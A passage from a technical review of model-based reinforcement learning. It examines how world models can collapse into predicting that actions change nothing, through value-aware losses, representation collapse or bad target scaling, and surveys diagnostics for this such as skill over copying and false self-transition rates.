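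If the sign is reversed, so that the model minimises value, useful actions come to resemble waiting, whereas a maximiser has this effect on harmful ones. Suppose an action moves the agent with probability 0.9 to a state worth 1 more, and fails with probability 0.1. A minimiser with the same kind of penalty predicts failure with probability 0.45 at λ = 0.5 and 0.94 at λ = 0.2. In the corridor, where stepping towards G is useful, the minimiser rather than the maximiser would therefore predict that the agent stays put. If the dataset came from an agent that mostly waited, little in it would contradict the prediction. This follows from the formula, but Rigter and colleagues did not observe it.

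In their experiments, the adversarial term helped overall. Across 12 datasets from simulated running and hopping robots, the total score was 826 with the term and 694 without it. On six maze datasets, the totals were 67 and 46, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, while the best learner without a model scored 378. On some datasets, the agent did best with w = 0. Making the model pessimistic is one way to keep a policy from exploiting the model's errors. Other methods make the rewards or values that train the policy pessimistic instead.

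### Is optimism useful for exploration?

An agent that can still act in the environment has a reason to prefer optimism. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem that control theorists identified in the 1970s. If an agent fits its model by maximum likelihood and always follows the best policy for that model, the model may become accurate only about the results of that policy. The agent then sees exactly the return it predicted and has no sign that a better policy exists.

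The wait/go agent could end up in this position without any value loss, because its data fit a model in which *go* does nothing as well as one in which *go* leads to G. Kumar and Becker's solution, from 1982, was to choose the model that maximises

α(t) × (best return possible in the model) + (average log-likelihood of the data)

where t is the number of observed transitions. The two models tie on likelihood, so the first term selects the one in which *go* leads to G. The agent tries *go* and finds out whether it does. If it doesn't, the failed attempts lower the likelihood of the optimistic model until the other one wins.

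For this to work, α(t) must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that t × α(t) keeps growing. With α(t) = 1/√t, the weight falls from 0.1 after 100 transitions to 0.01 after 10,000, while t × α(t) rises from 10 to 100. The bias stays strong enough to break ties but can't outweigh consistent evidence in the long run. Kumar and Becker proved that, on average over time, the model then converges to the true dynamics and the policy to an optimal one.

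Mete and colleagues adapt the idea to DreamerV3, a recent version of the Dreamer agents. They add a loss on imagined rollouts that makes transitions more likely when a better-than-expected return follows, plus a term that keeps the predictions varied. They keep all of the agent's usual losses on real data. On the Atari benchmark limited to 100,000 steps, the average score rose from 97% of human performance to 153%. In longer runs of 40 million steps, their agent scored nearly twice as much as DreamerV3 on Private Eye but no better on Montezuma's Revenge, although rewards are rare in both games. An average over games can depend heavily on a few large gains, but the results make it hard to argue that a value term in the model's training is always harmful.

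Optimism in the model has several drawbacks. An optimistic model needs real experience to correct it, so the benefit disappears when the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Even with access to the environment, the agent has to take a harmful action to learn that it is harmful, which does little damage in a video game but may do a lot on a real robot. Optimism that doesn't fade also makes the agent permanently risk-seeking, as VMBPO's choice in the windy environment showed. Finally, optimism only encourages exploration if the model considers the good outcome possible. Once a model is certain that *go* does nothing, reweighting its predictions can't make it predict G again.

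### Training the model on real rewards only

All of these models change the return that the agent imagines. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, instead trained a model to raise the return that the agent actually receives. They hid the environment from the agent most of the time, a technique they call observational dropout. At each step, the policy received the real observation with some probability, and otherwise received the model's prediction from the previous observation and action. The input wasn't labeled as real or predicted. A search similar to an evolutionary algorithm adjusted the policy and the model to increase the real reward, without any loss that compared the predictions with what happened.

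This removes the incentive for falsely optimistic predictions. Predicting that the pole is upright while it is falling doesn't raise the return, because the pole falls anyway and the reward drops. But the model only has to be accurate where errors would lead to worse actions.

In one task, the agent had to swing up and balance a pole attached to a cart. It succeeded when it saw only 10% of the frames, and about half the time when it saw 5%. To test how much the world model had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it and tried them on the real cart. The better ones swung the pole up but balanced it only briefly. In one model, the pole came to rest at an angle instead of upright. The researchers explain that balancing is easy if the agent occasionally sees the real pole, so the model had to learn only the swing. When the agent could see most frames, it didn't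 need the model, and the model never learned the dynamics.

In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical model predicted the next view reliably when the agent moved down or right, but not when it moved up or left, and two directions were enough to score well. Freeman and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and real views. This correlation would be low whether the model predicted that moving up changed nothing or predicted something unrelated.

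In the car-racing experiment, the model came closer to predicting no change. The agent could still drive with 70% of the frames hidden. Its model output the change in the latent state, so an output of zero meant no change. The model learned how actions shifted the car relative to the road, and it tried to predict upcoming curves. But it tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view or the model had predicted one. On a straight road the view changes little and the right steering stays the same, so leaving out this motion did the policy little harm. The observation is qualitative, and the model still used actions, since its predictions responded to steering.

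## How does a collapsed representation make the dynamics trivial?

An encoder can also lead a model that works on latent states to predict that nothing changes. If the encoder gives every observation the same latent state, the next latent state always equals the current one, and a predictor that returns its input unchanged (the identity) is exactly right. This is representation collapse. Unlike the false transitions discussed so far, which connect states that the model can tell apart, it involves no mistake by the transition model, because the encoder has already discarded everything that could change.

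### Merged states and false transitions

Suppose an encoder places the cells A, B, C and G of the four-cell corridor on a line. The latent loss is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the cell that actually came next. For a step from B to C, the loss is:

| Model | Latents of A, B, C, G | Prediction for stepping from B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 |
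| False self-transition | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| False self-transition, latents ten times smaller | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Collapsed encoder | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A loss on real transitions penalises a model for wrongly predicting that a state will stay the same, but it does not penalise a collapsed encoder. The encoder produces both the input and the target, so training can reduce the loss by changing the target.

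Shrinking the latents has a similar effect. If the encoder multiplies every latent state by a constant c between 0 and 1 and the predictor adjusts to match, all distances shrink by c and the squared error shrinks by c². The latents still hold the same information, since dividing by c recovers the old ones. *SJEPA* (Huang, 2026) proves more generally that any reversible relabelling of the latent states gives an equally good predictor. A low latent loss therefore means little unless something fixes the scale. A value loss doesn't fix it, because the value function can multiply its input weights by 1/c and give the same outputs.

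### When the one-state world is the best solution

SJEPA belongs to a family of models called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which train an encoder and a predictor to match latent states without reconstructing the observations. Its predictor is a short symbolic equation plus a neural correction. The training objective adds a penalty for long equations and large corrections to the prediction error. Huang's Proposition 4.5 gives conditions under which a collapsed model minimises this objective:

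- The encoder can output one fixed vector, z₀, for every observation.
- Some available predictor returns z₀ when its input is z₀, whatever the action.
- That predictor has the lowest possible penalty.
- No term in the objective is negative, and the distance from z₀ to itself is 0.

The collapsed model has a prediction error of 0 and the lowest possible penalty, so no other model can have a smaller total.

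Many predictors besides the identity return z₀ when given z₀, so a collapsed encoder doesn't force the predictor to be the identity elsewhere, but the penalty can favour the identity. In Huang's experiments, the predictor adds a learned change to the current latent state, so an empty equation with no correction predicts no change. In a deterministic environment, an accurate model with distinct states can also reach zero prediction error, but it usually needs a longer equation, so the penalty usually favours the collapsed model.

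The proposition shows that the collapsed solution is a minimum, but not that training will reach it. Huang reports that training did reach it in a pendulum experiment without constraints on the representation.

### How a stop-gradient can keep states apart

Many agents learn by predicting their own future latent states, a method called self-predictive learning, and still avoid complete collapse. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why for a simplified case. Let Φ be a table with one row per state and k numbers in each row, and let P be a matrix that predicts the next row from the current one under a fixed policy. They prove that ΦᵀΦ, which records the lengths of the columns and the angles between them, never changes during training if three conditions hold:

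- P is always the best possible predictor for the current Φ.
- A stop-gradient surrounds the target.
- The updates are infinitely small.

In the proof, as in a least-squares fit, the best predictor leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every column of Φ. The update to Φ is a combination of those errors, so it is perpendicular to the columns and rotates them without shortening them or bringing them closer together.

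An example with two states and one latent number per state shows why the conditions matter. The agent moves to the other state with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1. The latents start at 1 and 0, and the predictor multiplies the current latent by p. The best p is 0.1. One update with a learning rate of 0.1 gives:

| Training | New latents | Length of the column |
|---|---|---|
| Best p, with a stop-gradient | 1 and 0.009 | 1.00 |
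| Best p, without a stop-gradient | 0.901 and 0.018 | 0.90 |
| p fixed at 1, with a stop-gradient | 0.91 and 0.09 | 0.91 |

Without the stop-gradient, the optimiser reduces the error by shrinking the target. In the last row, the predictor is the identity, and each latent moves towards the average of the latents that follow it. After ten updates, the difference between the two states falls from 1 to 0.14. So each failure can lead to the other. If something else keeps the predictor at "nothing changes", a stop-gradient won't prevent the encoder from merging the states. This follows from the update rule, but the paper reports no experiment on it.

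Even in the first row, the encoder collapses if training continues. The column keeps its length of 1, as the theorem requires, but both latents approach 0.71, so the encoder no longer distinguishes the states. The theorem rules out complete collapse only when there are two or more independent columns, because the columns of a constant encoder are all multiples of one another.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to predictors that use the action, encoders that read a history of observations, and targets computed by a lagging copy of the encoder. The extended theorem still assumes a linear encoder and predictor, a predictor that has fully adapted to the encoder, and infinitely small updates. It also assumes that no reinforcement-learning loss trains the encoder, so the result does not cover most working agents.

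### What happens when the conditions fail

Tang and colleagues trained two-column representations on 100 random environments. With a stop-gradient and the best predictor, the columns stayed nearly perpendicular, but they began to align when the researchers removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. Representations also partly collapsed at ordinary learning rates, though they still captured information about the transitions. This can happen because each finite update adds a small perpendicular piece to every column, and those pieces may point in similar directions.

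Real agents can't compute the best predictor at every step. Tang and colleagues suggest that these agents come close because the predictor is usually a much smaller network than the encoder and can learn faster.

Ni and colleagues tested larger, nonlinear encoders on simulated robots. They encoded batches of 512 observations, each as a latent state of 50 numbers, and estimated the rank, which is the number of independent directions the latents use. The rank started at 50. When gradients could flow through the target, it collapsed and the agents earned less reward. The collapse was worse in tasks with larger observations. With stop-gradient targets, the rank fell much less.

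These agents also trained the encoder with a value loss, so a value loss alone doesn't keep the latents spread out. A low rank can be harmless, since a simple task may need only a few directions, but here the returns fell as well.

On 20 grid-world tasks in which the agent sees only part of the grid and rarely gets a reward, the representation kept its rank only when the targets came from a lagging copy of the encoder. When they came from the current encoder, it lost rank even with a stop-gradient. The theorem treats the two kinds of target alike, so it doesn't explain the difference.

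### Does self-prediction favour slow features?

A latent state can vary widely across the environment and still hardly change from one step to the next. For such slow features, the correct latent dynamics are close to the identity. Whether training tends to select these features depends on how the agent moves.

Tang and colleagues describe each feature by its eigenvalue λ. The feature's expected next value is λ times its current value. A feature with λ near 1 barely changes, one with λ near −1 changes sign at each step, and one with λ = 0 can't be predicted from its current value. They show that training tends to favour the features with the largest absolute λ. The result assumes that transitions are symmetric (going from one state to another is as likely as going back), that all states are equally common, and that the columns of the representation matrix start out perpendicular and equal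 in length. Training can also stall before it finds the best features.

In a corridor of 20 cells, an agent steps left or right at random and stays put when it hits an end wall. One feature varies gradually from one end to the other, and another alternates in sign from cell to cell. The table gives λ for each feature and the squared error of predicting no change, 2(1 − λ), as a multiple of the feature's variance.

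| Feature | λ, always moving | Error | λ, waiting half the time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.988 | 0.025 | 0.994 | 0.012 |
| Alternating | −0.988 | 3.98 | 0.006 | 1.99 |

Self-prediction favours neither feature if the agent always moves, but if the agent waits half the time, the gradual feature is far more predictable. Self-prediction therefore favours slow features when the policy often waits, because they are then the most predictable.

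Once the representation consists of slow features, copying the current latent state produces only a small error. In the corridor, this error is at most 2.5% of the variance, while a predictor that used the action could reach an error of 0. Rescaling doesn't help, because the error and the variance grow together. As with a value-matching loss, the loss is nearly flat because neighbouring states look almost alike.

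Averaging over actions can also make a representation leave out features that the agent controls. A switch that the agent flips at random half the time has λ = 0, so a representation with few columns would tend to omit it, even though the switch is perfectly predictable once the action is known. Tang and colleagues describe an extension with a separate representation and predictor for each action. For the action *flip*, the switch would have λ = −1 and be among the favoured features.

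All these values of λ come from applying the theory to toy environments. The theorem doesn't cover the corridor with a policy of "always step", because its transitions aren't symmetric. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) provides some qualitative evidence from a trained model. When a separately trained decoder turned the model's latent states into pictures, those from early in training showed mainly slow features. The latents captured more of the scene later.

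### What the remedies constrain

Self-predictive agents usually rely on more than a stop-gradient. Each of the common additions rules out a constant encoder, at least when the data vary in the relevant way, but they leave different things free:

| Remedy | What it requires | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and value losses | Different latents for states with different rewards or values | Whether other states merge, and the scale |
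| Reconstruction | Enough information to redraw the observation | The scale |
| Contrastive loss | A prediction closer to the true next latent than to other latents | How far a latent moves in one step |
| Variance and covariance terms | A minimum spread in each coordinate, and little correlation between them | Which features the coordinates record |
| Gaussian regulariser | The same bell-shaped spread in every direction | Which features the latents record |

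Reconstruction helps when every part of the observation matters and hurts when much of it is noise. Ni and colleagues tested a close relative of reconstruction, predicting the next observation, against predicting the next latent state. Predicting the observation worked better in grid worlds, where observations are clean and fairly small. For simulated robots, they added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation. As the noise grew, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted latent states.

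A contrastive loss trains the model to pick the true next latent state from a set of candidates. With 128 candidates, a constant encoder can do no better than chance, which gives a loss of ln 128, or about 4.85. But if the wrong candidates come from other episodes, copying the current latent state can work well, because that state is usually closer to the next one than to a state from another episode. Adding the current state to the wrong candidates would directly penalise copying, except where nothing really changes.

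There is little direct evidence on how contrastive losses compare with the other remedies. For *PlayVirtual*, a method for learning from imagined trajectories, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2021) built a baseline from the networks of CURL, an agent with a contrastive loss, but replaced that loss with self-prediction. After 100,000 steps on six simulated control tasks, the median score was 719 for the baseline and 560 for CURL. But CURL's loss compares altered copies of the same image and doesn't involve dynamics, and the training settings also differed, so this isn't a clean test of the loss.

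LeWorldModel uses a Gaussian regulariser. It is a JEPA that learns from recorded images and actions without rewards, stop-gradients or lagging encoders. Its loss is

(latent prediction error) + λ × (mismatch with a Gaussian)

where λ is now a weight, set to 0.1 by default. To compute the mismatch, the program projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions and compares the distribution along each with a bell curve of mean 0 and variance 1. A constant encoder puts all the latents at one point in every direction, and shrunken latents have too little variance, so both incur a penalty.

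Maes and colleagues tested planning on Push-T, a block-pushing task, with three training runs and 50 test trajectories. LeWorldModel succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 78% for PLDM, an earlier JEPA that uses variance and covariance terms. A model that avoids collapse by freezing an encoder pre-trained on other images reached 92%. LeWorldModel's success rate stayed above 80% for λ between 0.01 and 0.2, but dropped sharply at 0.5, where the regulariser outweighed the prediction error.

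Adding a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel lowered its success rate from 96% to 86%. Maes and colleagues suggest that the loss made the encoder store visual details that planning doesn't need. The size of the effect is uncertain because the standard deviations were about 3 and 8 points over three runs.

The regulariser may be too strict for a simple world. In Two-Room, an agent moves between two rooms, so two numbers are enough to describe its position, yet the regulariser pushes the latents to fill a space of about 200 dimensions evenly. LeWorldModel planned worse there than both other models, and Maes and colleagues suggest this mismatch as a reason. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) applies the Gaussian regulariser within several fixed random subspaces instead of the whole latent space, which is a weaker requirement.

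### Why a spread-out representation can still ignore actions

A variance or Gaussian regulariser acts on the encoder's outputs and has no gradient with respect to the predictor's parameters, so it can't train the predictor to use the action. Only the prediction error can do that, and only if the latents encode something that actions change.

Suppose each episode has its own background colour, and the encoder records only that colour. The latents are well spread across the dataset and can satisfy a regulariser on a small latent space. But the latent never changes within an episode, so the dynamics model can predict perfectly by copying its input, whatever the action. A regulariser that compares latents from different trajectories at the same time step, as LeWorldModel's does, won't penalise this. Most tasks don't have enough constant features to fill a large latent space, but the example shows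 that spreading out the latents isn't enough to prevent trivial dynamics.

PLDM's loss includes three terms that concern change over time. One penalises the distance between consecutive latent states, which directly rewards latents that change slowly. Another requires each coordinate to vary within a trajectory. The third, an inverse-dynamics term, trains a network to recover the action from two consecutive latent states, so the encoder has to record what the action did. When Maes and colleagues tuned PLDM on Push-T, the best weights were 0.2 for the slowness term, 0.7 for variation over time and 0 for inverse dynamics. The best version therefore had no term that made the encoder record the effects of actions. Even with such a term, the separate predictor could ignore its action input, but its prediction error would then be higher.

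The action inputs to LeWorldModel's predictor have no effect at the start of training, and the predictor learns to use them only if doing so reduces prediction error. It clearly learned to use them in Push-T, where planning succeeded 96% of the time with goals 25 time steps away. The planner tries many action sequences and keeps those whose predicted final state is closest to the goal. If the predictor had ignored actions, every sequence would have scored the same, and the planner could not have succeeded so often.

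The Two-Room result separates the encoder from the dynamics more clearly. A linear readout recovered the agent's position from the latents of LeWorldModel and PLDM with a correlation of 0.996 for both, yet LeWorldModel planned worse. Maes and colleagues conclude that the gap may come from the dynamics model or the planner rather than from missing information. In Push-T, removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the predictor during training, reduced success from 96% to 78% under the same regulariser.

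Even if the encoder spreads its representations well, the predictor can still ignore the action when the recorded behaviour is one-sided. Nam and colleagues included LeWorldModel in their study of models trained on expert behaviour because the same trajectories shape both its encoder and its predictor.

*PlayVirtual* trains on random imagined actions to get past the limits of recorded behaviour. A forward model predicts where a sequence of actions leads, a backward model retraces it, and a loss penalises any difference between the starting latent state and the one the backward model returns to. Yu and colleagues argue that good dynamics must satisfy this cycle consistency. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because if both models return their input unchanged, the loss is zero whether or not the encoder has collapsed.

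The forward model therefore also learns to predict latent states from real trajectories. With both losses, the median score on Atari games limited to 100,000 steps rose from 37.1% of human performance for the self-predictive baseline to 47.2%. Adding a backward model without imagined trajectories gave only 38.4%. When the researchers blocked the cycle loss from changing the forward model, the score was 44.0%, so most of the gain came from a better encoder. Letting the loss change the forward model too added another 3.2 points, which makes widespread copying unlikely in these agents. But for an untried action, the forward and backward models could still satisfy the cycle loss by predicting that nothing happens.

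## How can one tell a collapsed model from a correct one?

A prediction that nothing changes is often correct. *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models* (Saanum, Dayan and Schulz, 2024) gives the example of a video game character that stays where it is because it is facing a wall. Waiting usually changes nothing either, and if the agent acts very often, almost every transition leaves the state nearly unchanged. A cart rolling at half a metre per second moves only 1 cm between decisions if the agent makes 50 of them a second. A high rate of no-change predictions is therefore not evidence of collapse by itself, and has to be compared with what actually happens in the environment.

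### Commands that change nothing

Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *CLAW*, examined this in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. They took about 34,000 transitions from recordings of human players and computed the average change per pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If the average was at most 0.001, they counted the transition as static. About 78% of the static transitions were real no-ops. The other 22% came from some other command, usually a move into an obstacle and less often a failed attempt to place or craft something. (The 22% is a share of the static transitions, so it doesn't tell us how often moves fail.)

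The picture changed after some no-ops because the status display updated or something else in the scene moved. A model that predicted the no-op's outcome for every command would therefore sometimes predict change, and a test that checks only for unchanged pictures could miss the collapse.

The pixel threshold can also miss small changes that might matter to the player. In a 64 by 64 pixel image, the size CLAW takes as input, about four pixels could flip from black to white without crossing the threshold.

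### Does the model beat copying?

The cheapest test compares the model's error with the error of copying the current state:

skill = 1 − (model error) / (copy error)

A perfect model has a skill of 1, and copying has a skill of 0. A model can have an error that looks small and still have little skill. If its error on held-out transitions is 0.038 and the error of copying is 0.040, its skill is only 0.05.

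A correct model can have low skill, because even the best possible model hardly beats copying when most of the change in the test data is random flicker. A collapsed model can also have high skill. Suppose the agent is on the conveyor belt that carries it one cell per tick, and it waits half the time and steps one extra cell the other half. Copying the current cell gives squared errors of 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average. A no-op copier predicts the belt's motion but misses the extra step, so its squared errors are 0 and 1, or 0.5 on average. Its skill is therefore 0.8, although it ignores the action. A second baseline that predicts the no-op's outcome for every action reveals the problem, because the no-op copier's skill against it is 0.

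In *Prediction or Persistence?*, Maheshwari (2026) applied the copying test to pretrained video models. Given a clip from a first-person household video, each model had to pick the true continuation from eleven candidates in the same video. Random guessing would succeed 9.1% of the time. Maheshwari then repeated the 27,000 trials with the predictor replaced by the identity function, so that the model picked the candidate most similar to the clip it was given.

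V-JEPA 2.1 was right 73.6% of the time with its predictor and 44.4% of the time by copying the present. The larger of two V-JEPA 2 models was right 43.7% of the time with its predictor, more than four times chance, but copying was right 39.6% of the time. When the continuation was one second long, the smaller V-JEPA 2 model did worse with its predictor (45.2%) than by copying (50.0%). The continuation's length matters because copying is less accurate further into the future. With V-JEPA 2.1's encoder, the accuracy of copying fell from 55.4% at one second to 30.8% at four.

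DINO-WM scored 13.6%, which is above chance but below the 31.5% scored by copying. The model takes actions as input, and the household videos don't include any, so Maheshwari fed it zeros and treats the size of the gap as illustrative. The V-JEPA results are more solid, but they cover only prediction without actions, and a predictor can beat copying by a wide margin and still be useless for choosing between actions.

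A collapsed model can still get a high score on ordinary accuracy measures if most of the picture never moves. *World Action Verifier* (2026) therefore measures accuracy on the moving parts. *SelfWAM* (2026), which builds a world model for robot control, warns that nearly static predictions can also score well on measures of visual consistency.

### Predicted and observed self-transitions

A more direct test counts, for each action, how often the model predicts no change and how often nothing really changed. Suppose that in held-out recordings an agent tries to move right 200 times and an obstacle blocks it 40 times:

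| Model | Predicts no change | In the 40 blocked moves | In the 160 real moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Right rate, wrong places | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Collapsed | 200 | 40 | 160 |

The first two models have the same overall rate of 20%, so that rate can't tell them apart. The last column gives the false self-transition rate, the share of real changes for which the model predicts no change. It is 0%, 20% and 100% for the three models. Results on blocked moves are worth reporting too, because a model can also err by predicting that the agent walks through walls. Ayalew and colleagues describe a version of this error as their method's main limitation, since the model learns what transitions look like but not which ones the environment permits.

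In a continuous world, "no change" needs a threshold that suits the time step. Halving the step roughly halves the movement, so a fixed threshold could make an accurate model look collapsed. The researcher should apply the same threshold to the real and predicted movement, and try several. Some models output only a single average prediction. If a move succeeds half the time and such a model can't predict when, it minimises squared error by predicting half a step, so it never predicts "no change". With latent states, representation collapse would make the real latents constant too, so the real and predicted rates of "no change" would match at 100%. It therefore helps to check first that the latents differ between observations.

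The main weakness is that recordings contain only the actions the agent took. If it never tried *go*, there is no observed rate for *go*.

### Changing the action and nothing else

A researcher can test whether a model neglects actions by holding the state fixed and having the model predict the next state for every action. The Action Following Score in *World Action Verifier* divides the spread of these predictions by the true spread, measured by running the same actions in a simulator.

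Gaggar and colleagues compare the effects themselves. As described earlier, their score is the error in the predicted effect of changing an action, divided by the size of the true effect. The difference between the two scores shows up in cell B of the four-cell corridor. Put A, B and C at positions 0, 1 and 2, so that waiting leads to 1 and stepping leads to 2. Here are four possible models:

| Model | Wait | Step | Average error | Skill over copying | Spread, predicted / true | Error in the effect |
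|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Collapsed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Actions swapped | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shifted by 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

A model that swaps the two actions has a perfect spread, because the spread doesn't depend on direction. The error in the effect distinguishes the swapped model from the collapsed one. A constant shift doesn't change this error, because it cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other. Such a shift often doesn't matter for planning, though a shift of 0.3 would matter near a cliff.

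This method requires returning the environment to exactly the same state and trying the other action. Gaggar and colleagues note that this limits it to simulation for now, and that nobody has yet established how closely the score predicts success at planning. They also changed actions only slightly. A model might respond correctly to small changes to familiar actions and still be wrong about an action the agent never takes, so a test for this collapse should replace actions entirely.

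Without a simulator, a researcher can still measure how much a model's predictions vary with the action. *SelfWAM* generates several futures from one starting image, changing the action but keeping the sampling noise the same, and averages how much the futures differ. If the noise also changed, a model that ignored the action would still produce varied futures. Without the true outcomes for comparison, however, a low spread doesn't show whether the model has collapsed. Nam and colleagues note that low sensitivity to the action on their own measure need not mean that the predictions are wrong. In a dead end, for example, most actions really do have the same outcome.

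*ActSWM* (2026) adds two requirements. Different action sequences should lead to distinguishable futures over several steps if their real consequences differ, and the action should be recoverable from the change between two consecutive latent states. The second requirement can't hold everywhere. In Crafter, for example, a blocked move to the left and a blocked move to the right may leave the same picture. A fair test would therefore compare a classifier's accuracy at recovering actions from predicted transitions with its accuracy on real ones.

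Another test needs only recordings. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) keeps the observed outcome fixed and gives the model the correct action, a zero action or the reversed action. If the model always predicts that nothing changes, its error should be the same for all three. In 256 episodes per task, reversing the action raised the error of all three action-conditioned models, so none of them ignored the action.

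The effect could be small, though. In the block-pushing task Push-T, the wrong action raised DINO-WM's error by 0.003, while a colour edit that changed the picture by a similar amount raised it by 0.050. A zero action also isn't always a no-op, because if a robot's actions are target positions, zero is a command to move to the origin.

### The spread of imagined advantages

What a planner needs is a difference in predicted worth between actions, and one can measure that directly. For each state, compute r + γV(s′) for every action in the model and take the gap between the highest and the lowest. (Subtracting V(s) to get the advantages doesn't change the gap.)

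The gap between stepping and waiting should be reported for each state, because a collapsed model can have a higher average gap than a correct one. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the true gaps in A, B and C are 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1. Suppose the model has no separate flag for the end of an episode, and every transition collapses while the values and predicted rewards stay correct. The gaps in A and B fall to 0. In C, the model predicts that stepping earns the reward of 1 and also leaves the agent in C, which is worth another 0.9, so the gap rises to 1.0. The average gap therefore rises from 0.09 to 0.33.

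The gap also depends on the value function. Early in training, when all values are near zero, even a perfect model gives no gap unless the rewards differ. To check whether the transition model is causing a small gap, one can apply the same value function to the real next states. If the gap is small there too, the transition model isn't the cause.

A large gap between the imagined values of two actions might still favour the wrong one. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) checked this in ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, by trying different actions from the same point and comparing the real outcomes. Among pairs with different outcomes, the action with the higher imagined value did better 84% of the time in the group with the largest gaps, and close to half the time, as expected by chance, in the groups with smaller gaps. A partial collapse would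 move more pairs into the groups with smaller gaps, so the number of pairs in each group matters as much as the accuracy. Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal a model that halved every gap, because the order of the actions would stay the same.

### When bad scaling looks like collapse

An agent can fail in a way that resembles this collapse even when its model is not trained on value error. The best-documented case is MBPO, which trains its policy mostly on transitions generated by a model trained to maximize likelihood.

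In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) compared MBPO with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the same learner without the imagined data. They used six simulated robot tasks from OpenAI Gym and fifteen from the DeepMind Control Suite, which runs on the same physics engine, with six runs per task. MBPO matched or beat SAC in Gym, but in six of the DeepMind tasks it never improved on a random policy, while SAC learned right away.

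A model's error can be measured as a percentage of the size of the true next observation and reward. In one study, this error settled well below 25% in the Gym tasks and above 100% in the DeepMind tasks with a one-legged hopper, which is worse than predicting zero for everything. However, this measure is a poor test for whether a model just copies the current observation. If an observation vector has length 10 and changes by 0.5 per step, copying it gives an error of only about 5%.

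Their first paper tried several remedies without closing the gap. Their second, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2026), traced much of the failure to the targets that the model learns to predict. MBPO's model predicts the change in the state and the reward together, without putting them on a common scale. In a plain squared-error loss, a 10% error on a quantity of size 50 adds 25 to the loss, while missing a reward of 1 adds only 1. MBPO's loss is more complicated because it also involves predicted variances, but it had a similar effect on the reward predictions. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the predicted rewards clustered near zero although the real ones were positive. Since 95% of each training batch was generated by the model, the value estimates fell too.

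Rescaling each target fixed the problem with the rewards. The other problem was that the model predicted the change in the state instead of the next state, which made its predictions much more uncertain in these tasks. On the seven tasks that the second paper counts as failures, rescaling alone gave modest gains, and predicting the next state without rescaling gave almost none. With both changes, the agent learned well and beat SAC in all but the two hopper tasks. Removing a contact sensor, whose readings jump abruptly, let the agent match SAC in one of those two.

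This was mainly a collapse of predicted rewards, and the papers don't report false self-transitions, but bad scaling could cause those too. As Saanum and colleagues note, many world models predict only the change in the state. If one coordinate typically moves by 10 and another by 0.01, predicting no movement in the second adds only 0.0001 to a squared-error loss. The model could therefore learn to predict that this coordinate never changes, even without any pressure from values. Computing the skill over copying separately for each coordinate would reveal the problem, and rescaling the targets should then fix it.

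### When the "action" isn't an action

Collapsed and correct models can also look alike among latent-action models, which learn from videos without action labels. One network takes two consecutive frames and infers a short code, the latent action. A second network predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code.

Ayalew and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. The code may carry so little information that the predictor ignores it and uses only the current frame, which makes it look just like a model that ignores actions. Or the code may contain the next frame, in which case the predictions are excellent but the model has learned nothing about what actions do.

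They measure the first failure by replacing the inferred code with a random one and recording how many decibels of image accuracy this loses. A loss of 10 decibels means the squared error has grown tenfold. For the second, they take a code from one scene and apply it in other scenes where the player issued the same command. If the error rises, the code carried something specific to its original scene. The resulting leakage score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is ideal.

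In Crafter, the earlier model AdaWorld made predictions that hardly depended on the code, even though its leakage of 0.01 looks nearly perfect. Replacing its code with a random one reduced prediction quality by only 0.15 decibels, or about 3.5% more squared error. CLAW had a leakage of 0.28 and lost 8.3 decibels with random codes. The dependence score isn't a reliable guide to planning, though. AdaWorld still reached its goal in 53% of Crafter planning trials, while a version of CLAW without its safeguard against leakage lost 2.5 decibels with random codes and reached the goal in only 27%.

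In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) detected the second failure using pairs of robot videos with the same movements but different robot arms. They inferred the code from a current frame with one arm and a next frame with the other, then used the model to predict from the current frame, and the prediction showed the second arm. Compared with normal predictions, accuracy fell by 7.3 decibels when measured against the true next frame, but by only 1.9 against the frame with the wrong arm. They also prove that in a linear version of such a model, with a background that varies in every direction, the best solution always puts some of the future background into the code.

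A model with this fault can pass the copying test and show a wide spread across codes, but it fails when an agent has to choose a code before the next frame exists. Transferring codes between scenes exposes the fault. As with MBPO, the model has no value loss, so a value loss can't be the cause.

### Switching off the value gradient

To test whether value errors caused a collapse, one could train two copies of an agent that differ only in whether those errors can influence the transition model. Both copies would start with the same accurate transition model. In one copy, stop-gradients would block every path from the value loss to the transition model's parameters, while the values, rewards and encoder train as before. If value errors are responsible, that copy should have a lower false self-transition rate.

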